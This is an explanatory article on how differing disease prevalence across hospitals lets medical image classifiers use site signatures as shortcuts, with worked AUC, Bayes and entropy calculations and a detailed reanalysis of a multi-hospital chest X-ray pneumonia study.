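# Confounding by hospital in pooled medical imaging data

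## Why hospitals pool images, and how site becomes a confounder

Confounding by hospital is a source of error in diagnostic software that learns from medical images. It can arise when researchers pool scans from several hospitals and the disease is more common in one hospital's scans than in another's. Scans also differ between hospitals in ways unrelated to disease, such as the make of the scanner, the noise, or the lettering in the corner of a film. A program can use those differences to estimate roughly where a scan came from, and so how likely the patient is to be ill, without using any sign of illness in the scan. It then scores well on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data but may do worse on scans from other hospitals.

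"Site" here means the hospital, dataset or study that an image came from. In some studies, the unit that matters is a single ward or scanner.

### How a classifier learns, and how researchers test it

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that gives an image a score, with a higher score meaning that disease is more likely. Researchers build one from images that already have labels. For a chest radiograph (chest X-ray), the label might be "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and it may come from a radiologist's report, a laboratory test or a fresh reading by an expert. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, prefer the term "reference standard" to "ground truth" for the benchmark used to judge a model, because a medical label may itself be uncertain.

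The network contains millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure feeds it labelled images, compares its scores with the labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the average error. Nobody specifies which part of the image the network should use, so it can learn to use any property of the pixels that lowers the error.

A large network can memorise its training images, so its error on them is a poor measure of how well it handles new ones, and researchers hold some images back. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the usual three-way split: a training set, a smaller set for monitoring progress and choosing settings, and a test set that stays untouched until the end. They also warn that teams reuse the test set over successive rounds of development, which makes its scores too optimistic.

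Which hospital the test images come from matters as much as whether the model saw them in training. If a group trains a model on films from two hospitals, North and South, an *internal test* uses films from North and South that were held back from training. An *external test* uses films from a third hospital that supplied no training films. Many papers call either test "validation", a word that Tejani and colleagues discourage because it is ambiguous.

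The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, three are in the right order and one (0.4 against 0.6) is not, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

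### Why groups pool hospitals

Some diseases are too rare for any one hospital to study. Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, has an incidence of about 3 in 100,000 people. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) used scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites to train a network that outlines the tumour. The scans never left their hospitals, because in federated learning each site trains the model on its own images and sends back only the updated parameters. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* used the same method on microscope images of a rare muscle disease, for which two sites in two countries had only 90 patients between them.

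For common diseases, hospitals pool images mainly to get variety. Models trained at one institution often do worse at the next, which *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a Thai study of chest radiographs, attributes to differences in equipment, scanning protocols, prevalence and labelling conventions. A network trained on many scanners and many kinds of patient should perform better at a new hospital. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025), in *ReXGradient-160K*, released 160,000 chest X-ray examinations from 79 US medical sites partly for this reason, since most comparable collections come from a single institution.

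There is some evidence that pooling helps models work at new hospitals. Pati and colleagues tested their final model on scans from six sites they had kept out of training. It outlined the parts of the tumour 15 to 27% better than an initial model trained on 231 public cases. However, most of the gain was already present with 2,471 training cases, and more than doubling that number made no significant difference. They caution that extra data may not help if it adds site bias, for instance because scanner settings differ or because patients in poorer regions are diagnosed later.

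Confounding by hospital is also less of a risk when the task is outlining a tumour than when it is diagnosis. Every patient in that collection had glioblastoma, so there was no "ill or well" label that could be correlated with the hospital. When the label is a diagnosis, differences between sites in the proportion of ill patients can create that correlation. Keeping the images at each hospital does not solve this problem, because the shared model still learns from every site's images and labels.

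### The causal diagram

Suppose again that North and South pool their images. North contributes 1,000 chest films, 600 of them labelled "pneumonia", and South contributes 1,000, with 100 labelled "pneumonia". *Prevalence* is the share of a set of images labelled as showing the disease. Here it is 60% at North, 10% at South and 35% in the pool. It describes the collected images and may be a poor guide to how common pneumonia is in either town.

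Suppose also that technicians at North place a small metal letter in the corner of each film to mark left and right, while South adds the mark digitally. The metal letter is a *site signature*, meaning any property of an image that makes its site easier to guess. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found similar metal tokens in their films in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Most signatures are less obvious. Noise, brightness scaling and file compression can all be signatures, and a radiologist might never notice them.

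The causal diagram has four points: site, disease, image and label.

- An arrow runs from disease to image, because pneumonia clouds the lung. Another runs from disease to label, because the label is an attempt to record the disease.
- An arrow runs from site to image, because the scanner and its operators shape the picture.
- A line joins site to label. It may pass through disease, if North's patients really are sicker, or go directly, if North's readers call a film positive more readily.

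Image and label are therefore connected both through the disease, which a radiologist relies on, and through the site. Site is a *confounder* because it is associated with both the look of the image and the label, which makes the two correlate for a reason other than the disease. Training rewards the network for using either connection.

If images do not reveal which site they came from, the network cannot act on the difference in prevalence. If North and South have equal prevalence, the metal letter by itself carries no information about pneumonia. However, *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes how disease may also look different in two groups of patients, and its analysis extends to places that use different machines. For example, if one hospital scans its patients earlier in the illness, a faint shadow may mean one thing at North and another at South. A network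 can then gain from recognising the site even when prevalence is equal.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, sort films into a two-by-two grid by whether a disease and a misleading cue are present. Their disease is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and their cue is the chest drain, a tube used to treat it. The same grid works for hospitals, with site as the cue. *Aligned cases* are images whose label matches what their site's prevalence would suggest, which here means North's 600 positive films and South's 900 negative ones. *Misaligned cases* are the rest, North's 400 negative films and South's 100 positive ones. A shortcut rule that called every film from North positive and every film from South negative would be right on all 1,500 aligned cases and wrong on all 500 misaligned ones, giving 75% accuracy without using any information about the lungs.

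An internal test does not expose such a rule, because the held-back films come from North and South in the same proportions as the training films, and the metal letter predicts pneumonia in them too. Zech and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, where a network fits its training images so closely that it fails on new images from the same source. Here the pattern holds on new images from North and South, but there is no reason to expect it to hold at a third hospital.

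### Why prevalence differs between hospitals

Large differences in prevalence are easy to find. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a study of a commercial product at four centres, gives the share of positive cases for each finding:

| Finding | Centre A (299 cases) | Centre B (250) | Centre C (312) | Centre D (79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 1.7% | 27.6% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
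| Nodule or mass | 4.0% | 18.8% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| Consolidation or opacity | 4.7% | 27.6% | 21.5% | 27.8% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 4.3% | 30.4% | 26.3% | 32.9% |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung) | 0.3% | 6.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Centre D has the highest share of pleural effusion and no cases of pulmonary oedema. If a network trained on data like these, recognising Centre D would raise its score for effusion and lower its score for oedema. Some of the counts are very small (Centre A's 0.3% is a single patient), so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 4% and 33% is too large to be due to chance alone.

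The most obvious reason site becomes a confounder is case mix, since hospital wards hold sicker people than outpatient clinics. In the collection of Zech and colleagues, most X-rays from one hospital system were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while another system supplied only outpatient X-rays. The same contrast exists within a single hospital if intensive care and the outpatient clinic use different machines. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* raises the extreme case of an X-ray machine in a dedicated COVID-19 ward. A network could then identify COVID-19 patients by recognising the machine.

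Referral determines which patients are examined. Doctors send patients for a skin biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious, as Castro and colleagues point out, so a dataset labelled with biopsy results does not represent skin lesions in general. Hospitals whose referral rules differ in strictness will have different shares of positive scans, even if they serve similar populations. Referral can also change how the disease looks in the images. Jones and colleagues give the example of ultrasound services that receive patients at different stages of illness because local referral policies differ.

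Researchers also raise prevalence on purpose. A random sample of scans may contain very few positives, so a team may collect equal numbers of cases and controls, or take its positives from a specialist centre and its healthy scans from elsewhere. The study design then determines the prevalence, so it can't be used to estimate the next patient's chance of having the disease.

Finally, hospitals may use different thresholds for calling an image positive. The software Zech and colleagues used to extract labels from one hospital's reports counted a film as positive even when the radiologist had only raised the finding as a possibility. The labels from the other two sources were stricter. Castro and colleagues mention centres with slightly different grading scales, and trainees who read films alongside senior radiologists. Two hospitals with identical patients could report different prevalence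 for reasons like these. A network that recognises the site then learns that hospital's labelling practices.

Case mix, referral, enrichment and labelling thresholds can all produce the same table of percentages. Jones and colleagues stress that the data alone often cannot separate these causes, although they need different treatment. Their rule of thumb is to imagine the setting where the model will be used and ask whether the link would still hold there. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, for example, so it is reasonable for a model to estimate age from a brain scan and use it. Similarly, if North will keep treating sicker patients and the model will be used only at North and South, the hospital is legitimate information. Using a link that comes from enrichment or a loose labelling rule can't be justified this way. To find out which cause applies, somebody has to reconstruct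 how each hospital's images and labels came into the collection.

### Visible, predictive, used

Discussions of site often conflate three questions: whether the site can be identified from the image, whether it predicts the label in the dataset, and whether the model uses it.

It is usually easy to show that images carry information about their site. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) shrank brain scans to 12 × 12 × 12 values, and a simple classifier could still tell, with few mistakes, which of six sites each scan came from. "Site" here covers the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruited, so some of this information may reflect differences between patients. Rahbar adds that predicting an attribute successfully does not show where the information came from.

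Whether site predicts the label depends on which cases were collected, and it can be checked without the images by counting the positive and negative labels at each hospital. The answer can change when cases are added or removed, even if the remaining films stay the same, and it can differ between findings, as at Centre D.

The hardest thing to establish is whether a model uses the site. A model *encodes* the site if another program can read the site from the model's internal features, and *relies* on it if the site changes the model's predictions. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* makes this distinction for patient attributes. It separately measures how strongly a model encodes an attribute and how fairly the model treats the groups, then checks whether the two vary together. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Encoding Versus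 Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*.

Kina and Petersen argue that there is no reason to expect a classifier to ignore a cue that is identifiable in the image and correlates with the label. This is a sensible default assumption, but it does not hold for every cue. *DDxBasis* (2026) compared a chest X-ray classifier's AUC on pairs of films where a cue agreed with the labels and pairs where it contradicted them. For view position (whether the beam passes through the chest from the back or the front), the difference was 0.225, which shows clear reliance on the cue. For rotation of the film, it was 0.046, just under the limit of 0.05 that the study had fixed in advance. Because a result so close to the limit would be weak evidence by itself, the study also filled in the black corners that mark a rotated film. The difference did not shrink, so the classifier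 was not using the corners, even though they were clearly visible.

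## How unequal prevalence makes the hospital predict the disease

Suppose a radiologist knows that a third of the chest films from one hospital show pneumonia, but only about one in eighty from another. She would be right to suspect pneumonia more strongly when she sees a doubtful shadow on a film from the first hospital than when she sees the same shadow on a film from the second. Standard training, with no correction for site, pushes a network towards the same adjustment. Bayes' rule explains the adjustment and gives its size.

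### The site offset

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A prevalence of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5. To get the odds for one patient, multiply the odds at the patient's hospital by the film's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often lungs that look like this occur among ill patients than among healthy ones. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

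log-odds of disease, given the film = log of the likelihood ratio + log-odds of the site's prevalence

The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the image. The prevalence term is the same for every film from a given site, whatever the lungs look like.

In the collection of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The odds of pneumonia before examining a film are therefore 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH, a ratio of about 43. A film with a likelihood ratio of 10, which is fairly strong evidence, has an 84% chance of showing pneumonia if it comes from Mount Sinai and an 11% chance if it comes from the NIH. For an NIH film to have the same probability of pneumonia as a Mount Sinai film, its likelihood ratio would have to be about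 43 times as high.

If a network can tell the two hospitals apart, the best predictor on the pooled data includes a *site offset*, an amount added to or subtracted from an image's score because of its site signature. Across both hospitals, 10.3% of films are positive. Relative to that average, recognising a film as Mount Sinai's multiplies the odds that it is positive by 4.5, and recognising it as the NIH's divides them by 9.4.

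A constant offset is exactly right only if pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals and differs only in how common it is, because otherwise the likelihood ratio also depends on the site. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which predicts antibiotic resistance at several sites, states this assumption before using the same formula to adjust predictions from one prevalence to another.

Training finds the offset because the offset lowers the measured error. The usual measure, cross-entropy, is lowest when each score equals the true share of ill patients among films that look alike. In a hypothetical pool with equal numbers of films from Mount Sinai and the NIH, a program that gives every film the pooled prevalence of 17.7% has an average cross-entropy of 0.467. A program that gives Mount Sinai films 34.2% and NIH films 1.2% gets 0.354, about a quarter less, without using any information about the lungs.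 The offset is also easy for a network to represent. The last step of a typical classifier adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, so a single feature that responds to the hospital is enough to produce the offset.

Kina and Petersen argue that, in general, unconstrained training calibrates each group of images to that group's own prevalence. Two other papers derive the result for simple models. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) shows that the best linear classifier for an environment uses background features whenever they are informative about the label, even if that relationship would not hold elsewhere. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) shows that the best classifier for one task gives zero weight to a second task's feature only if the two tasks' labels are uncorrelated.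 Real networks only approximate these ideal predictors, so the theory predicts the direction of the offset more reliably than its exact size.

The offset matters most for ambiguous films. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) proves that if the inputs separate ill from healthy patients perfectly, the best score ranks them perfectly both within and across groups, so group membership adds nothing. Chest films are far from separating patients with and without pneumonia perfectly.

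Using the offset is sometimes reasonable. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) argues that a correlation of this kind is useful prior information when a scan is ambiguous, as long as the model uses the prior of the population it is examining. Without that adjustment, the prior makes predictions worse. In the paper's tests on chest X-rays, the AUC of an ordinary model fell as the correlation in the test films moved away from the one in training. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) likewise attributes miscalibration after a shift to the gap in log-odds between the old prevalence and the new one. At a third hospital with Mount Sinai's case mix and the NIH's scanners, the model could give odds that are 43 times too low.

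### Signatures that only hint at the hospital

A site signature can help predict disease even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the pool has equal numbers of films from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and a signature identifies the right hospital 80% of the time, for ill and healthy patients alike. Of the films that look like Mount Sinai's, 80% come from there and 20% come from the NIH, so the disease prevalence among them is 0.8 × 34.2% + 0.2 × 1.2%, or about 28%. The same calculation gives about 8% for films that look like the NIH's.

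| Accuracy in naming the hospital | Disease among films that look like Mount Sinai's | Disease among films that look like the NIH's | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 17.7% | 17.7% | 1 |
| 60% | 21.0% | 14.4% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 27.6% | 7.8% | 4.5 |
| 95% | 32.6% | 2.9% | 16 |
| 100% | 34.2% | 1.2% | 43 |

Even at 60% accuracy, the signature shifts the odds by more than half. Weak signatures can also combine, so noise, brightness and compression might together identify the hospital almost perfectly, even if each is a poor guide alone. Removing the most obvious marker from the films may therefore leave much of the offset in place.

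If disease were equally prevalent at both hospitals, every row of the table would look like the first, because any mixture of their films would contain the same share of disease.

### How the offset raises the pooled AUC

In pooled data, many of the pairs behind the AUC combine images from different hospitals. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, wrote the pooled AUC as a weighted sum over the possible combinations of groups. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give the same decomposition with the weights written as counts:

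pooled AUC = sum over all sites i and j of (Pᵢ × Nⱼ) ÷ (P × N) × AUCᵢⱼ

Here Pᵢ is the number of diseased images at site i, Nⱼ is the number of healthy images at site j, and P and N are the totals. AUCᵢⱼ is the chance that a diseased image from site i scores higher than a healthy image from site j. When i = j, it is the within-site AUC.

The imaginary hospitals North and South show how the weights work. North has 600 diseased films and 400 healthy ones, and South has 100 and 900, which makes 700 × 1,300 = 910,000 pairs:

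- 330,000 pairs have both films from the same hospital.
- 540,000 pairs set a diseased film from North against a healthy one from South.
- 40,000 pairs set a diseased film from South against a healthy one from North.

A predictor that uses only the site gives all of North's films one score and all of South's films a lower one. It ties on the 330,000 within-site pairs, ranks 540,000 of the cross-site pairs correctly and ranks the other 40,000 incorrectly. Ties count as half, so its AUC is 705,000 ÷ 910,000, or 0.775. This is the *site-only baseline*, the AUC a predictor can reach without using the images.

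With two sites, a quicker way to calculate the site-only AUC is to average the share of diseased films that come from the high-prevalence site and the share of healthy films that come from the other site. Here the shares are 600 ÷ 700 and 900 ÷ 1,300, which again average 0.775. When prevalence is equal at the two sites, the shares add up to one and the site-only AUC is 0.5, regardless of the sites' sizes.

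A pooled AUC can therefore be high even when the score ranks cases poorly within a group. Sudjianto and Liu construct an example with six cases in two clusters where the pooled AUC is 0.889 but the AUC within one cluster is 0.5. Within-group AUCs do not reveal an offset between groups either, because adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves their order unchanged. In a criminal-justice dataset, Kallus and Zhou found similar AUCs within two racial groups, 0.737 and 0.701, but the AUCs for cross-group pairs were 0.604 and 0.813, depending on which group the positive case came from. A gap like that is a direct sign that the score ranks members of the two groups differently.

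An offset can also lower the pooled AUC. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, simulated a diagnostic marker that was equally accurate at two centres but ran higher at one of them. When the centre with higher readings also had a larger share of ill patients (83% against 36%), the pooled result overstated the marker's accuracy. When both centres had 50%, the pooled result understated it. The decomposition explains the second result. With equal prevalence, the offset favours the ill patient in half of the cross-centre pairs and the healthy patient in the other half. An offset large enough to rank every patient from one centre above every patient from the other would order the first half correctly and the second half incorrectly, giving an average of 0.5 across these pairs.

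Doctors usually choose between patients at their own hospital, so pairs of patients from different hospitals are irrelevant to that choice. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, recommend estimating the AUC in each centre and then combining the estimates. Their model predicted death after brain injury from age, motor response and pupil reactions in 2,081 patients at 35 European centres. The overall AUC was 0.80 and the average across centres was 0.77, but they estimated that the AUC at a new centre could plausibly be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95.

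### The pneumonia study

Zech and colleagues provided the founding experiment on this problem in radiology. They collected 158,323 frontal chest films from three hospital systems:

| Hospital system | Films | Patients | Average age | Films labelled "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
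| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 39 (1.0%) |

The researchers trained one network on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both. Each was a DenseNet-121, a standard design with about seven million parameters, pretrained on ordinary photographs. Each learned to detect nine chest findings, but the study assessed only pneumonia. At both the NIH and Mount Sinai, the researchers assigned 70% of patients to training, 10% to monitoring and 20% to testing, with no patient in more than one set. They used Indiana's films only as an external test of the pneumonia networks.

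The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test films, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on the NIH films when each set was tested alone. After outside review, the researchers added a site-only baseline, which ranked films purely by disease prevalence at their hospital and had an AUC of 0.861.

That figure is consistent with the shortcut. The published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply about 3,000 positives among the 8,388 Mount Sinai test films and about 265 among the 22,062 from the NIH. By these estimates, Mount Sinai supplies 91.9% of the diseased films and the NIH supplies 80.2% of the healthy ones. The average of these two shares is 0.860.

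The same counts show where 0.931 comes from. Pairs within Mount Sinai make up 18.2% of all pairs, pairs within the NIH 6.5%, and between-site pairs the remaining 75.3%. If x is the share of between-site pairs that the joint network ranked correctly, then

0.931 = 0.182 × 0.805 + 0.065 × 0.733 + 0.753 × x

and x is about 0.98. Repeating the calculation for the other networks gives this comparison, in which the between-site column is derived and the other AUCs are the published ones:

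| Predictor | Within Mount Sinai | Within NIH | Between sites (implied) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.79 | 0.773 |
| Trained on Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.89 | 0.862 |
| Trained on both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.98 | 0.931 |
| Site only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.861 |

Adding the NIH films to Mount Sinai's barely changed how well the network ranked patients within either hospital. The pooled AUC rose from 0.862 to 0.931 almost entirely because the network got better at ranking films from one hospital against films from the other. On those comparisons, it did no better than the site-only predictor. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, while keeping the joint network's order within each hospital, would also give an AUC of 0.931.

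Recognising the hospital may explain only part of the 98%. The network trained only on Mount Sinai films had no training signal for recognising NIH films, yet it still ranked 89% of the between-site pairs correctly. Many of Mount Sinai's inpatients probably did have worse-looking lungs. The increase from 89% to 98%, with almost no improvement within either hospital, is better evidence of a site offset than the 98% alone.

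The difference also affects decisions. The researchers set a threshold for each test set that would catch 95% of the pneumonia in it, as a screening programme might. On the pooled films, the joint network cleared 70.6% of those without pneumonia. With separate thresholds for each hospital, it cleared only 45.1% at Mount Sinai and 23.4% at the NIH. If the network did rank every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, the pooled threshold would flag all of Mount Sinai's films and miss roughly 60% of the pneumonia at the NIH.

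The same pattern appears in mammography. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a cancer classifier on examinations from a US centre and a UK collection. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the US screening test set and 31.4% of the UK one. The classifier's AUC was 0.838 on the US examinations, 0.892 on the UK ones and 0.945 on the two combined, which they call the AUC paradox. Calculated from their counts, predicting cancer from the site alone gives an AUC of 0.876 on the combined set, higher than the classifier's AUC on the US examinations. They also reproduced the effect without images by simulating two sets of scores, each with an AUC of 0.7, at prevalences of 20% and 80%. Adding a large offset to the second set raised the pooled AUC to 0.85.

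### Recognising the hospital and the ward

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to test whether a film's hospital system could be identified from the image. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test films (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

The signature was spread over most of the image. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH films into a grid of 49 regions and measured how confidently the network could identify the NIH from each region alone. On average, 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty, and no film had fewer than 21 such regions. The metal markers for left and right were especially influential, but covering them would have left many other clues. The network's internal features also varied more with hospital system than with pneumonia.

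Departments within one hospital were just as easy to distinguish. Another network sorted Mount Sinai's portable films by department, correctly labelling all 5,805 inpatient and 449 emergency department films in the test set. The researchers worked out why only afterwards, by looking at the films. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films had distinctive lettering and inverted colours, so that air appeared white.

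Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1%) than among the other patients (32.8%), so recognising the ward could help a network predict it. The gain would be small, because the odds differ by a factor of only 1.4 and more than nine in ten of these films came from inpatients. A predictor using only the ward would have an AUC of about 0.51. The ward was as easy to identify from the films as the hospital, but it was far less predictive of the label.

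### The engineered cohorts

These recognition tests show what a network can detect in a film, but the network trained on both hospitals gives only indirect evidence of what it uses to make predictions. In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues varied the prevalence of pneumonia at each hospital. They assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Every cohort had a pneumonia prevalence of 5%, equal in men and women, but the proportion of cases from each hospital varied. They trained a network on each cohort and tested it on held-out films from the two hospitals and on the films from Indiana.

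The site-only figures in this table follow from the design, and the other AUCs are the published ones, with 95% confidence intervals for Indiana:

| Cohort | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Site-only AUC | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| Mount Sinai mild | 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
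| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| NIH mild | 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| NIH severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

The internal AUC rose with the imbalance, whichever hospital had more of the pneumonia, and every increase over the balanced cohort was statistically significant. The design held the hospitals, the cohort size and the overall number of cases constant, so this is strong evidence that the imbalance itself raises the internal AUC. The effect does not depend on Mount Sinai's patients being sicker, since it also appeared when the NIH had nearly all the pneumonia.

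The effect was larger when Mount Sinai had the excess, even though the site-only AUC is the same in both directions. Nearly all the diseased films in a severe cohort come from one hospital, so almost all the within-site pairs in the decomposition do too. This may explain the difference, because the single-hospital networks ranked pneumonia more accurately at Mount Sinai (AUC 0.802) than at the NIH (0.750). A network that ranked every film from the high-prevalence hospital above every film from the other, and matched those AUCs within each hospital, would score about 0.90 on the Mount Sinai severe cohort and 0.88 on the NIH severe cohort. The observed values were 0.899 and 0.849.

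At Indiana, all four networks trained on unbalanced cohorts had lower AUCs than the network trained on the balanced cohort. This part of the evidence is weaker because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the published significance tests do not compare the balanced network with the others at Indiana. They compare each network's internal AUC with its own AUC at Indiana, and the internal AUCs are inflated for the unbalanced cohorts.

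### What the external test can and cannot settle

On the Indiana films, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815, significantly below its internal score of 0.931. The networks trained on one hospital scored even lower there, 0.725 for the NIH network and 0.756 for the Mount Sinai network. The network trained on both hospitals was therefore apparently the best of the three for a new hospital, even though its internal score was the most inflated.

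The internal test's AUC of 0.931 and Indiana's 0.815 are not directly comparable, because three quarters of the pairs behind 0.931 were between-site pairs, and Indiana, which counts as one site, has none. The fairer comparison is with the joint network's within-site AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733, and 0.815 is slightly above both. On this evidence, pooling did not make the network worse at ranking Indiana's patients, but it did make the internal test a poor predictor of the network's performance there.

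The joint network may have done better because it learned from more films and more kinds of patient than either of the others. A network trained on an unbalanced pool can therefore learn something useful about lungs while also learning a site offset. Comparing the three original networks mixes the harm from the imbalance with the benefit of more data, whereas the engineered cohorts isolate that harm by holding the amount of data fixed. Later studies have compared pooled with single-hospital training more directly.

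An external AUC can also miss an offset. If the network had added the same amount to the score of every Indiana film, every probability would have been wrong, but the AUC would not have changed because the films would have stayed in the same order. The AUC falls only if the offset varies between films, for instance because some resemble Mount Sinai's and others the NIH's, or if the network has learned less about pneumonia because identifying the hospital was an easier way to reduce its error. Either could explain the lower AUCs at Indiana for networks trained on the unbalanced cohorts.

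Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so each one accounts for 2.6% of the pairs of positive and negative films used to calculate the AUC. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.745 to 0.885 for the joint network, 0.674 to 0.838 for the Mount Sinai network and 0.644 to 0.807 for the NIH network. With so few cases, neither the joint network's apparent advantage nor the absence of a significant drop for the two single-hospital networks is reliable. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of cases may have hidden real drops in performance.

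## Auditing the pooled data before training

An audit of a pooled collection starts by counting how many images of each label came from each hospital. The site-only AUC of 0.861 in the pneumonia study depends only on these counts, so anyone could have calculated it before training a network. The audit needs a table with one row per image, giving the label, the patient, the site and whatever the hospitals recorded about how they made the image.

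### Counting labels by site and by finer units

The first table gives the number of positive and negative images from each site. Each finding has its own version of the table because the differences between sites vary by finding. In Zech and colleagues' data, pneumonia was 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, but nodules were four times as common at the NIH (5.6% against 1.3%), and emphysema rates differed little (3.1% at Mount Sinai and 2.2% at the NIH).

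It helps to count patients as well as images. CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of mammograms, has one set for masses and another for calcifications (calcium deposits), each with its own official split into training and test images. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, found that combining the two sets puts 31 patients in both the training and test data, although neither set has this overlap alone.

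The next tables divide each site by ward, scanner, view and period. Suppose North's 1,000 films come from two wards:

| Ward at North | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 480 | 20 | 96% |
| Outpatient clinic | 120 | 380 | 24% |

A predictor that ranks every intensive-care film above every outpatient film has an AUC of 0.875 within North, the average of 480 ÷ 600 and 380 ÷ 400. A network could therefore have a high within-hospital AUC by recognising the ward. To show that it detects pneumonia, its developers would have to compare films from the same ward.

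In general, it is best to test at the finest recorded unit that might be identifiable from the images and across which prevalence differs. Small samples limit how finely the data can be divided, since any AUC for North's intensive care uses just 20 healthy films. Some units also partly reflect the illness. Doctors send patients to intensive care because they are very ill, so comparing patients within the ward removes some real differences in severity along with the differences between machines.

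The right way to split or compare the data depends on the claim. In *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, Schuler and Schuler (2026) accept an ordinary random split as evidence that a classifier will work on new samples from the same contributors. To claim that it detects the condition itself, researchers must compare samples from the same source, and from the same batch and background where records allow. To claim that it will work at a new source, they must leave whole sources out of training.

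### How much of the uncertainty the site removes

A table with dozens of sites is hard to judge by eye, and *entropy* condenses it into one number. If a share p of the images is positive, the uncertainty about one image's label, in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of the label is 1 bit when half the images are positive and 0 when all have the same label. The *conditional entropy* is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the site is known. It is the average of the label entropies at each site, weighted by each site's share of the images.

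Across North and South together, 35% of films are positive, so the label's entropy is 0.934 bits. The entropy is 0.971 bits at North, where 60% of films are positive, and 0.469 bits at South, where 10% are. The hospitals contribute equal numbers of films, so the conditional entropy is the average of these two values, 0.720 bits. Knowing the hospital therefore removes 0.214 bits, or 23% of the uncertainty about the label.

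The table below repeats the calculation for three real cases. One is the Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD), which has two parts. According to Toufah and colleagues, the first part (D1) contains 544 benign and 563 malignant breasts, and the second (D2) contains 12 benign and 753 malignant.

| Images and unit | Entropy of the label (bits) | Entropy once the unit is known (bits) | Share removed | AUC from the unit alone |
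|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai portable films, by department | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.1% | 0.51 |
| North and South, by hospital | 0.934 | 0.720 | 23% | 0.78 |
| CMMD, by part | 0.878 | 0.639 | 27% | 0.78 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH, by hospital | 0.477 | 0.323 | 32% | 0.86 |

The number of bits removed is also how much the average cross-entropy, measured in bits, falls when a program predicts each site's own prevalence instead of the pooled prevalence. It is therefore the most that standard training can reduce the loss by using the site alone, before the network has learned anything about the disease.

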